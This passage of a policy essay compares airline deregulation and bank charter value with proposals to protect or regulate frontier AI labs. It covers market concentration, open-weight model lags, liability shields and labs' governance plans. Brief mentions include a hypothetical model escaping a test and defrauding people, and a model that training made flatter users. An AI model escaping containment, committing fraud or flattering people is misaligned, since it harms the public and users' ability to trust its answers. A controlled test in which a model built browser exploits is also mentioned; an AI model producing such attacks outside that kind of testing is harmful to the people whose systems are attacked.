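After that, the CAB decided which airlines could fly a route, and the FAA decided whether they were fit to fly. The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 phased out the controls on routes and fares and led to the CAB's closure in 1985. The FAA kept its safety powers, so a new airline still had to satisfy the FAA's inspectors, even though it no longer had to prove that the public needed it.

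### Accidents before and after 1978

If protection had been paying for safety, accidents should have become more common after 1978, or at least stopped falling as quickly. These rates come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9*:

| Year | Accidents per 100 million miles flown | Fatal accidents per 100 million miles flown |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 7.97 | 1.50 |
| 1965 | 5.40 | 0.59 |
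| 1970 | 2.05 | 0.30 |
| 1975 | 1.49 | 0.12 |
| 1980 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 1985 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 1990 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 1996 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

Fatal accidents are so rare that a single year's count can mislead. There was one in 1980 and seven in 1985. The table stops at 1996 because the official figures include many smaller aircraft from 1997.

In *Fear of Flying?* (1991), the economist Nancy Rose compared accident rates after deregulation with the trend from 1955 to 1977 and found no significant change. Rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, but she thought this could be chance. Barnett and Higgins estimated that passengers' risk of dying fell from 1 in 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

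An airline that wanted to save money could cut maintenance or hire less experienced pilots, so the causes of accidents are also informative. Oster and Zorn found that the established airlines' accident rate fell by 54 percent between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 percent, which makes widespread neglect of maintenance unlikely.

The evidence on new airlines is less clear. Barnett and Higgins put the risk of death at 1 in 870,000 flights on 19 new jet airlines, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. But the new airlines flew relatively little, and their figure is based on only three accidents that killed passengers, each on a different airline. Most studies that counted all accidents, which are much more common than fatal ones, found new airlines no worse. The economist William Evans estimated that they had about half the accident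 rate of established airlines in otherwise similar conditions, perhaps because inspectors watched them more closely.

Deregulation also let large airlines leave small towns, where commuter airlines with smaller planes often replaced them. On 60 such routes, Oster and Zorn's figures imply a risk of about 0.87 deaths per million trips on the larger commuter airlines, compared with 0.60 on the jets they replaced. The FAA had tightened its rules for commuter airlines in the late 1970s, and their passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Much of the improvement came in accidents caused by equipment failure and pilot error, which the new rules on maintenance and training were meant to prevent.

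Cheaper flights also attracted people who would otherwise have driven, which is far more dangerous. By one estimate, this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose considers that implausibly high, but calculates that even a fifth of the estimated shift from driving to flying would have saved more than 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers killed in airline accidents in any of the previous ten years.

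Flying kept getting safer long after deregulation. Worldwide, the risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22 (Fortune, 2025), which MIT News describes as halving about every ten years. Better technology and training probably explain most of this improvement, and they make it hard to rule out that deregulation slowed it slightly.

### Profit margins and accidents

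The national figures could hide cuts at airlines that were short of money. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for this effect in the records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She measured profit by the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin, because an accident can reduce profits in the year it happens.

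Her model took the form

expected accidents = departures × exp(a + bm + other factors)

where m is the previous year's margin, a sets the general level of risk, and b shows how the accident rate changes with the margin. The other factors included the average length of an airline's flights, its experience, its share of international flights and the year. Allowing for the year removed improvements in technology that all airlines shared.

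Rose estimated b at −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. A 7.6-percentage-point rise in the margin would therefore reduce accidents by about 7 percent, from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures at the rates of the early 1980s. This estimate is only weakly significant, but the effect was larger and more precisely estimated when she compared each airline with its own record in other years. That comparison makes it less likely that the result merely reflects good managers producing both high profits and few accidents.

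She also divided the airlines by size. Small ones averaged fewer than 75,000 departures a year, and large ones more than 225,000. For 26 of the airlines she examined incidents from 1981 to 1986 as well, meaning hazards such as near collisions that did not end in an accident. Her estimates imply these changes when an airline's margin rises by five percentage points:

| Size of airline | Change in accidents | Change in reported incidents |
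|---|---|---|
| Small | −13% | −19% |
| Medium | −9% | −13% |
| Large | −3% | +4% |

For large airlines, the effect on accidents was too small to distinguish from zero. Accidents were too rare to prove that the three groups differed, but the incident figures showed a clear difference. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records, because a careful airline may report more of its mistakes. Rose noted that if struggling airlines reported fewer incidents, the true effect at small and medium airlines would be stronger than the figures showed.

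Large airlines may find it easier to borrow money for maintenance in a bad year, and the FAA may watch them more closely. Either would explain why their safety depended less on profit. Rose suggested using the pattern to decide where to send inspectors, and said her results were not an argument for or against deregulation.

Later studies mostly support a link between airlines' finances and their safety. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* covers 372 airlines in 70 countries and reports fewer accidents at profitable ones. Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013), in *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry*, treated safety spending as the means by which an airline's finances affect its accidents, and obtained stronger results than earlier research. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, found that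 the American industry had more accidents and incidents when fuel prices and interest rates rose. He attributed this to managers' decisions rather than to stress among employees.

Safety may not rise steadily with profit, however. Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were well above or well below their targets, according to BYU News. A manager just short of a target may be the most tempted to cut safety spending. If so, a regulator who guaranteed a modest profit would not necessarily remove the temptation.

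The most direct support for protection comes from Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, who linked weaker competition among American airlines between 1995 and 2018 to better safety. But he measured how many passengers were injured in accidents, not how often accidents happened. A market can also become more concentrated through mergers, without a government keeping newcomers out. Sleiman recommends more safety audits, partly because they would make it harder for new airlines to enter. Audits could improve safety without making entry harder, so his results are better evidence for inspection than for restricting entry.

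### What a bank has to lose

Investors may value a bank at more than the loans and buildings in its accounts because its licence, or charter, is itself valuable. Economists call this extra value the charter value. *Sources of Bank Charter Values* explains that it can arise when banks do something other financial companies cannot and the law limits the number of banks. The owners expect future profits from this protected position, and they lose those profits if the bank fails.

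Government insurance protects depositors, so they have little reason to avoid a risky bank. If every bank pays the same insurance premium, taking more risk doesn't raise a bank's premium either. Shareholders keep the profit from a successful gamble, while the insurer bears much of the loss from a failed one.

Suppose a gamble brings the shareholders an extra profit G if it succeeds, but has a probability p of ruining the bank. They have invested capital K, and the charter is worth V. If they care only about average returns, they will take the gamble when

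(1 − p)G > p(K + V)

Say the gamble would earn $30 million if it succeeds, but has a 10 percent chance of ruining the bank and wiping out both the shareholders' $100 million investment and the charter. The expected gain is $27 million. If the charter is worth $300 million, the expected loss is $40 million and the shareholders refuse. If competition reduces the charter's value to $100 million, the expected loss is only $20 million and they accept.

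American banks' charters lost value as other financial companies, from the 1960s on, increasingly offered substitutes for bank deposits and loans. This competition weakened the banks' protection even where the law stayed the same. Bank failures rose sharply in the 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether the loss of charter value had made banks take more risk.

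He studied large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. To estimate charter value, he divided the market value of a company's assets by their value in its accounts. A company with $10 billion of assets in its accounts that investors valued at $10.2 billion would have a ratio of 1.02. The average ratio had declined as competition grew. Companies with higher ratios held more capital for their size and paid less interest on large deposits that the government did not insure. Holders of these deposits could lose money if a bank failed, so the lower interest suggests that they considered these companies' banks safer.

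Keeley concluded that competition had reduced charter values and banks had responded by holding riskier assets and less capital. His results fit the theory well, but the ratio measures more than protection from rivals. An efficient bank is worth more even in a competitive market, and investors will pay less for a bank they already think is in trouble. Some of the connection between low charter value and high risk could therefore come from risk reducing the bank's value.

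In *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, González studied 251 banks in 36 countries and reached a different conclusion about policy: stricter regulation went with lower charter values and more risk. Both studies still connect a valuable charter with caution, but they differ on what makes a charter valuable. Limiting competitors can raise a bank's profits, while restricting the bank's own activities can reduce them, and governments often do both.

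Protection can also make a bank's loans riskier. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò argued in 2005 that a bank with few competitors charges its borrowers more interest. Those borrowers may then take bigger risks to repay their loans, so more of them default. Whether protection makes banks safer on balance therefore depends on which effect is stronger, which can vary between countries and periods.

Capital also gives shareholders something to lose. In the example, if a regulator responded to the fall in charter value by making the shareholders invest $200 million instead of $100 million, their expected loss from the gamble would rise to $30 million, and they would refuse it again. A capital requirement can thus replace some of the caution that a protected charter provides, while still allowing new banks to enter the market.

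### Profits, licences and inspection for AI labs

Research on both airlines and banks suggests that a company's finances can affect the risks it takes. It offers much less evidence that protecting a company from competitors will make it safer.

A company is most likely to spend extra profit on safety when it already wants to but lacks the money, as may have been true of some smaller airlines in Rose's study. But protection must first raise profits, and under the CAB airlines spent most of the extra revenue on half-empty flights. A government that kept new AI developers out but left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google competing with one another could easily get the same result. The labs might spend their extra revenue on larger models and more chips. A state that wants more safety spending would do better to require it directly. Rose's findings would also be a reason for an AI regulator to watch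 labs in financial difficulty especially closely.

A valuable licence could make a lab more cautious, but only if the lab believed it would lose the licence for taking unacceptable risks. A bank that becomes insolvent can lose its charter even if nobody noticed the risks that bankrupted it. But a lab might take a serious risk and stay profitable, so a regulator would have to detect the risk and be willing to act on it.

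The larger the possible gain, the more a firm must stand to lose before it is deterred. If the bank's gamble could earn $300 million instead of $30 million, its capital and charter would have to be worth more than $2.7 billion together to deter it. A lab that hoped to dominate its industry by releasing a model early might expect a proportionally large gain. Its licence would then have to be extremely valuable, which would require keeping out a great deal of competition at the public's expense. The licence would also lose value if customers could switch to models it did not cover, much as banks lost customers to other financial companies. Requiring labs to hold capital or insurance against the harm they might cause would be a more direct deterrent.

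A regulator can inspect a lab whether or not the lab is profitable or protected from competitors. The FAA showed how strong this power can be in 1979, when it grounded every DC-10 in the country after one crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. Shares in the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10 percent of their value in the first four days after the crash and about another 10 percent when the FAA grounded the planes. When another DC-10 crashed in 1989, there was no similar grounding, and the shares moved roughly in line with the market. Rose thinks investors in 1979 may have feared the regulator more than the damage to the company's reputation, though two crashes are too few to settle the question.

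Passengers put only modest pressure on airlines to be safe. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that fatal accidents had almost no effect on an airline's traffic between 1960 and 1977. After deregulation, an airline that had a fatal accident seemed to lose the equivalent of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, but that estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 13 accidents. If the difference is real, competition gave passengers a little more power to punish an unsafe airline. Customers of AI companies may have even less information about safety to act on, because many of the dangers would fall on other people.

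Inspection is probably the most useful part of the airline model for AI labs, and some proposals would adopt aviation-style testing. But AI inspectors would start without the long operating records that inspectors of aircraft and reactors rely on, and protecting labs from competition would not provide them.

Limiting the number of labs could still make inspection easier. After 1978 the FAA received hundreds of applications from would-be airlines, and its flight standards staff concentrated on them for several years. An AI regulator with few experts might have the same problem. It could reasonably make new labs wait until it had time to examine them, as long as every lab that passed could enter the market.

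## Do frontier labs have a market position to protect?

Under the Civil Aeronautics Board, a protected route was valuable because other airlines wanted to fly it. The value of protection to a frontier lab also depends on its competitors. If AI models tend towards natural monopoly, the leading lab can expect to dominate without the government's help and has little reason to accept duties in exchange for protection. If competitors can catch up cheaply, a lab would gain far more from protection, but the government would have to restrain many more companies, including some in China.

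### The case for natural monopoly

Law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania have argued, separately and together, that AI has the features of a natural monopoly. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) sets out the argument before rejecting it. In that argument, a model is like a gas network because it costs a great deal to build and very little to use. Users also generate data that can improve the model, and a better model attracts more users, so a lab could turn a small early lead into a permanent one.

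*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that one company can cover many uses more cheaply than several specialists could, because the same model can plan a holiday or find errors in computer code. A newcomer also needs chips, skilled researchers and private data, all of which are scarce. Microsoft reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI. Vipra and Korinek considered user feedback a minor advantage at the time, and they expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

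They thought concentration could help or harm safety. A lab without close rivals is under less pressure to rush a model out, but if most of the economy relied on one model, a flaw in it would affect all those users at once. They wanted regulators to keep the market open to newcomers and to hold the leading labs to utility-style rules on price, quality and safety. Narechania and Sitaraman's remedies include price regulation and government funding for competitors. Scholars who make this case mostly want to impose duties on the labs, not shield them from competition.

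Narechania and Sitaraman also worry about concentration in chips and cloud computing. Goldstein and Salib agree that those markets look much more concentrated than the market for models. A lab that rents its computing power may therefore have a weaker market position than its suppliers. Google is better placed because it designs its own AI chips and owns a large cloud business.

### Fast followers

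According to Goldstein and Salib, this research came too early to account for cheap models that nearly match the leading ones, or for a change in how labs train their models. They say the same of a 2024 assessment by RAND, a research organisation.

OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a better model than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. That figure excludes the cost of the research that made such a cheap model possible, but a company that copied DeepSeek's published method would not have to repeat all of that research.

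Followers can get close to the leaders cheaply because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. A model's error falls roughly as

error = k × C^(−a)

where C is the computing used in training, and k and a are constants. If a is 0.05, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing ends up with an error only 12 percent higher. To halve its error, the leader would need about a million times as much computing. A 12 percent difference can still matter a great deal if it decides whether a model can finish a job.

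Better methods also keep reducing the cost of training a model that matches an existing one. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated that this cost halves every eight months. Goldstein and Salib compare this to building railways if the price of laying track had halved that often. A second company's line would still duplicate the first, but after a few years the wasted money would be trivial.

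They also doubt that user feedback gives the leader a lasting advantage. Labs now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. Progress therefore depends more on designing good problems than on having many users. In 2025 OpenAI found that training too heavily on users' preferences had made a model flatter people.

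Closed labs could gain a market position to protect by pulling ahead of open-weight models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies an area where this could happen, possibly through training directly on user feedback. A company that gives its model away gets little of that feedback from the copies other people run.

Goldstein and Salib think some market power is useful. They cite work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt suggesting that companies innovate most when they face real competition but can still profit from a breakthrough. A lab that leads for a few months and then loses its advantage may be close to that ideal, so they would leave the market alone for now. They sympathize with the argument that slower progress would be safer but treat it as a separate question, which a government negotiating over safety would find harder to do.

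### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to train and stays useful for a year. Customers want it to do a billion jobs, spread evenly over that year. Each job costs $2 to run, and customers will pay up to $6. The table compares a single developer, two developers that start together, and a leader that a follower matches after six months for a tenth of the training cost.

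| | Training ($ billion) | Running ($ billion) | Total cost ($ billion) | Price per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | $6 |
| Two developers | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | $4 if both just cover their costs |
| Leader and follower | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 | $6, then $2.40 |

A single developer would still cost the least, so this market meets the textbook definition of a natural monopoly even with the follower. Goldstein and Salib's title is therefore too strong if cost is the only test. But the follower wastes only $100 million, compared with $1 billion for a second full-price developer, and cuts the price by more than half.

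The leader earns $2 billion above its running costs in the first six months. It then matches the follower's price, keeps half the customers and earns another $100 million. After paying for training, its profit is $1.1 billion, but it would be $3 billion if the government kept the follower out. Protection is therefore worth $1.9 billion to the leader, and it costs customers $1.8 billion in higher prices.

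If the follower arrived after three months instead, the leader's profit would fall to about $100 million. The leader might then decide not to train the next model, and the follower would have no new model to follow. So a shorter lead makes protection more valuable to the lab and gives the government a stronger economic reason to offer it.

### The market in late 2026

No lab has pulled away from the others. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" in March 2026 and saw no problem with concentration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). In October, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability, with Google close behind, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Anthropic set a new record the next month. This is evidence against a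 single winner, but Vipra and Korinek also thought a few labs might share the lead.

Prices also show competition, though the leaders can still charge more. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model cost $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to it. GPT-5, its more capable successor, cost $1.25. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, while Anthropic charged twice as much for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Opus scored 58 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index and Kimi scored 55, so even a small lead seems to let a lab charge more. But list prices are only a rough guide, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job.

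The best evidence on followers comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, it was 64 days behind. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

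The gap persists, but rivals could still close it. By Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in an earlier estimate. Four months is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These figures may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Raschka notes that the labs may also have stronger models that they have not released. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity,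 Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

Many American companies find the followers' models good enough. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. The frontier labs therefore already compete with models that potential customers have built into their own systems.

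High training costs have not prevented competition among frontier labs. Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, expected this from the history of telephones in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, pointing out that several mobile phone companies had each built an expensive network. Together, the companies also answered thousands of law enforcement requests a day, so a government did not need a monopoly to get help with security.

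### Ways to keep competitors out

The labs have a lead worth protecting, but it lasts only months at a time. A government would have to slow the competitors behind them to extend it, and each available tool would leave some of those competitors unaffected.

A development licence would make it illegal to train a large model without permission. It would protect existing labs only if the government limited the number of licences. American officials already review some models informally. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" during talks with them before the general release of GPT-5.6. An American licence would not bind a developer in China, and it would become outdated quickly if it applied only above a fixed amount of computing. If the computing needed to match a given model halves every eight months, a developer could match a licensed model two years later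 with an eighth of the computing and might not need a licence.

Limits on computing power would reach further, because 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Officials could restrict chip exports or bar cloud companies from serving unlicensed developers. Yet Moonshot has stayed within a few months of the leaders. Tighter limits might lengthen that lag, but they could not remove models that people had already downloaded.

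A government could favour a few labs by buying only from them, but it can also withdraw that business quickly. In February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over the company's terms of use, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a partisan outlet. The House chairs wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Other private customers could still use any model.

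Restrictions on foreign models would affect those customers directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although detailed American standards did not yet exist, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A ban would probably work best on large companies with lawyers and auditors. It would not stop people from sharing copies privately, and companies abroad could keep using the cheaper models.

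Even a perfectly enforced ban would add only about three months to the labs' lead. American customers would turn from Kimi, which is about three months behind, to Ergo, which is about six months behind. In the example above, the extra three months would raise the leader's profit from $100 million to $1.1 billion. To protect the labs for longer, the government would have to restrict American open-weight models as well.

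OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a developer can't revoke access to such a model or update its safeguards after releasing the weights. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, says that rules based on such warnings could amount to regulatory capture. Both concerns are reasonable, since closed labs would benefit from restrictions on their free competitors and the danger is real. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If a bargain imposed safety duties only on the protected labs, anyone could still download a model with similar hacking ability about six months later.

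Some officials would instead target distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of someone else's. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency regards Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft. If competitors trailing the labs depend on distillation, stopping it could lengthen the labs' lead without banning any model. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) points out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor even after American labs had strengthened their defences. This suggests that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, has other ways to make progress, but distillation may still have played a part.

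### The disputed offer of 2024

The investor Marc Andreessen says that the Biden administration considered sheltering a few AI labs. He told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials he met in May 2024 said AI would be a matter of "two or three big companies working closely with the government", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He came away believing that the officials wanted the government to control the technology.

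Altman, whose company would presumably have been one of the two or three, denied the story on Weiss's podcast. According to TechCrunch, he said that OpenAI had attended meetings with officials and other companies, but that nobody had proposed limiting AI to a few firms. His denial covers only the meetings he knew about, so officials could have told Andreessen something different. Both men also had an interest in how people saw the matter. Andreessen invests in start-ups that such a plan would have hurt, and Altman would not have wanted to seem part of it.

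An earlier account might reconcile the two versions. On a podcast with Andreessen in July 2024, his business partner Ben Horowitz complained that the White House thought it knew "that only a few companies will be able to field big models", according to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. That sounds like a forecast based on the cost of training, similar to the one Vipra and Korinek made the year before. Officials who held that view could have expected to work with two or three companies without planning to keep the others out.

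## Proposals to trade legal protection for safety duties

Protecting frontier labs from competitors would be hard and might lengthen their lead by only a few months. Most written proposals for AI would instead protect labs from lawsuits or state laws, a protection that a legislature can grant by itself.

### Private certifiers and a liability shield

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), proposes the clearest exchange. It concerns tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully caused them an injury or loss. If a criminal used a lab's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal, who may be impossible to find. The hospital might also sue the lab for failing to prevent the misuse. Ball's plan would protect a certified lab from the hospital's lawsuit.

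The arrangement has four parts:

1. A government commission licenses private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A lab that wants protection chooses a certifier, meets its standards for safety and security, and goes through an audit every year.
3. While the lab is certified, nobody can sue it in tort over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
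4. The lab loses this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the certifier withdraws the certificate because the lab broke the rules.

A lab would still be liable for harm from its own activities, for instance if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. It would still have to obey civil rights and consumer protection law.

Ball points out that fraud victims can't sue the telephone company, and nobody expects a power company to pay when a customer misuses electricity. Intelligence has so many uses that a court could treat almost any harm as foreseeable. Lawsuits also tend to target the richest company involved rather than the one most at fault, and only about half the money awarded reaches the victims. If legislators do nothing, the first real safety standards for AI may come from a jury that knows little about the subject.

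The comparison with utilities is imperfect, because a lab can often recognise a dangerous request and refuse it, while an electricity company can't tell what its customers do with their power. Ball's own list of safeguards labs should provide includes monitoring for illicit requests. So shielding labs from lawsuits makes sense only if certifiers demand at least as much care as the fear of being sued would produce.

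Suppose better monitoring would cost a lab $30 million a year and prevent $50 million of harm to other people. A lab that had to pay for all the harm would buy the monitoring. If courts made it pay for only half, the monitoring would save it $25 million, less than it cost, so the lab would not buy it. A lab shielded from liability would save nothing, so it would buy the monitoring only if its certifier required it. Certification could therefore work better or worse than lawsuits, depending on the certifier's standards.

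Certifiers that compete for clients might attract them by demanding less. Ball would counter this by making a lax certifier risky for every lab that uses it. If one lab's poorly supervised model caused a major harm, the commission could revoke the certifier's licence, and all its other clients would lose their protection too. That threat would be less believable if most of the leading labs used the same certifier, because revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits over one company's failure.

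Ball also considers weaker forms of protection. The shield could weaken or end above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. Or the law could presume that a certified lab had taken reasonable care and let victims challenge that presumption with evidence, much as California's wildfire law does for a certified utility. Ball concedes that some labs might then decline to join. Even the full version is voluntary, so a lab that expected to win most lawsuits could avoid the duties by staying out.

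### How Senate Bill 813 lost its shield

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, introduced a similar idea in Senate Bill 813. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier itself and where Ball held a fellowship. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have chosen the certifiers.

The bill's legal protection was much broader than Ball's. It covered any injury or property damage from a certified model or application unless the defendant had acted intentionally, and it protected companies that used the technology as well as its developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not sue either the company or the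 developer.

The committee argued that a certified developer would have little reason to look for new dangers. Companies using its products would have a reason to avoid looking, since knowing about a danger could make the resulting harm seem intentional. The committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards to win business, and doubted that the attorney general could monitor them closely.

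California's consumer lawyers added that a court can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. In their view, the shield would matter most when the standards were inadequate. This is a strong objection to full immunity, but it doesn't resolve Ball's concern that a lab can't know in advance which precautions a jury will accept.

The trade associations TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, partly because they thought it gave companies too small a role in setting standards. They represent many businesses besides the frontier labs, but their opposition shows that generous legal protection does not guarantee industry support.

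In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken due care. By July 2026, the provisions listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) dealt with standards for AI auditors and no longer included the presumption.

The governor signed an even milder version on 9 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". Labs don't have to hire one. If a lab is sued after an audit that followed the state's standards, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law therefore doesn't shield labs from liability or impose any duty on them.

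### Duties that came without protection

While California was removing the legal protection from that bill, several states imposed duties on labs without offering any in return. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares these laws. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law in 2025, and Illinois approved Senate Bill 315 in 2026. All three require developers of the most powerful models to assess catastrophic risks, take steps to reduce them and publish a safety plan. New York also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

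These laws show that a state can impose some safety duties without giving labs anything in return. But the duties that passed most easily were closest to what labs already did. Legislators in California and New York removed compulsory outside evaluation from their bills before they became law, though Illinois did make outside audits compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

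Existing law also leaves the most important question, whether safety practices are adequate, to the labs. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no American law requires a lab's safety practices to be adequate for the risks it creates. ARI says each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

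Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary system for labs to give the federal government access to models before release. The order put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had also agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models.

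The government soon went beyond voluntary testing. On 12 June it blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. These actions gave labs a new reason to want a statute. A law that set fixed grounds for blocking a model and let labs challenge the decision in court would protect them from improvised orders.

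### The labs' own plans

The three best-known labs, or their leaders, published proposals within about six weeks. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, and Anthropic (2026) released its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July.

| Plan | What labs get | What labs owe | Who checks | What follows a breach |
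|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption of state laws on the same risks | Risk tests, published safety plans, annual audits, incident reports and a federal evaluation before release | CAISI and private auditors | Penalties, not specified; CAISI cannot block a release |
| Anthropic | At most, narrow preemption | Risk reports every six months, outside evaluation, incident reports within 15 days and strong security | Independent evaluators and a government agency | Fines that rise with revenue, and possibly a ban on new releases |
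| Hassabis | No legal protection | Voluntary testing at first, later a compulsory test | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | No US release without a pass, once the test is compulsory |

All three plans call for someone outside the lab to test the most capable models before release, and they would exempt smaller developers or less capable models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, all three would also have the United States set the terms for a body with international reach. They differ mainly on whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

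OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate models and recommend changes but leave the decision to the developer. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Evaluations would become mandatory only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's. In an essay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he says frontier models should pass technical tests and the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail. Anthropic is more tentative in its framework. It agrees that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but gives lawmakers a range of options and says they could begin with a lighter version.

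Under one of these options, an agency could act only if the lab or its evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the lab skipped a required report, used an unqualified or biased evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. The agency could not stop a model solely because its own staff thought it was dangerous. That would limit political interference but make the system depend heavily on the evaluators. Anthropic suggests having the government rate evaluators and assign them to labs at random, so that a lab can't choose a lenient one.

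Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger were serious enough. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Rivals quickly praised the plan, and Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its supporters.

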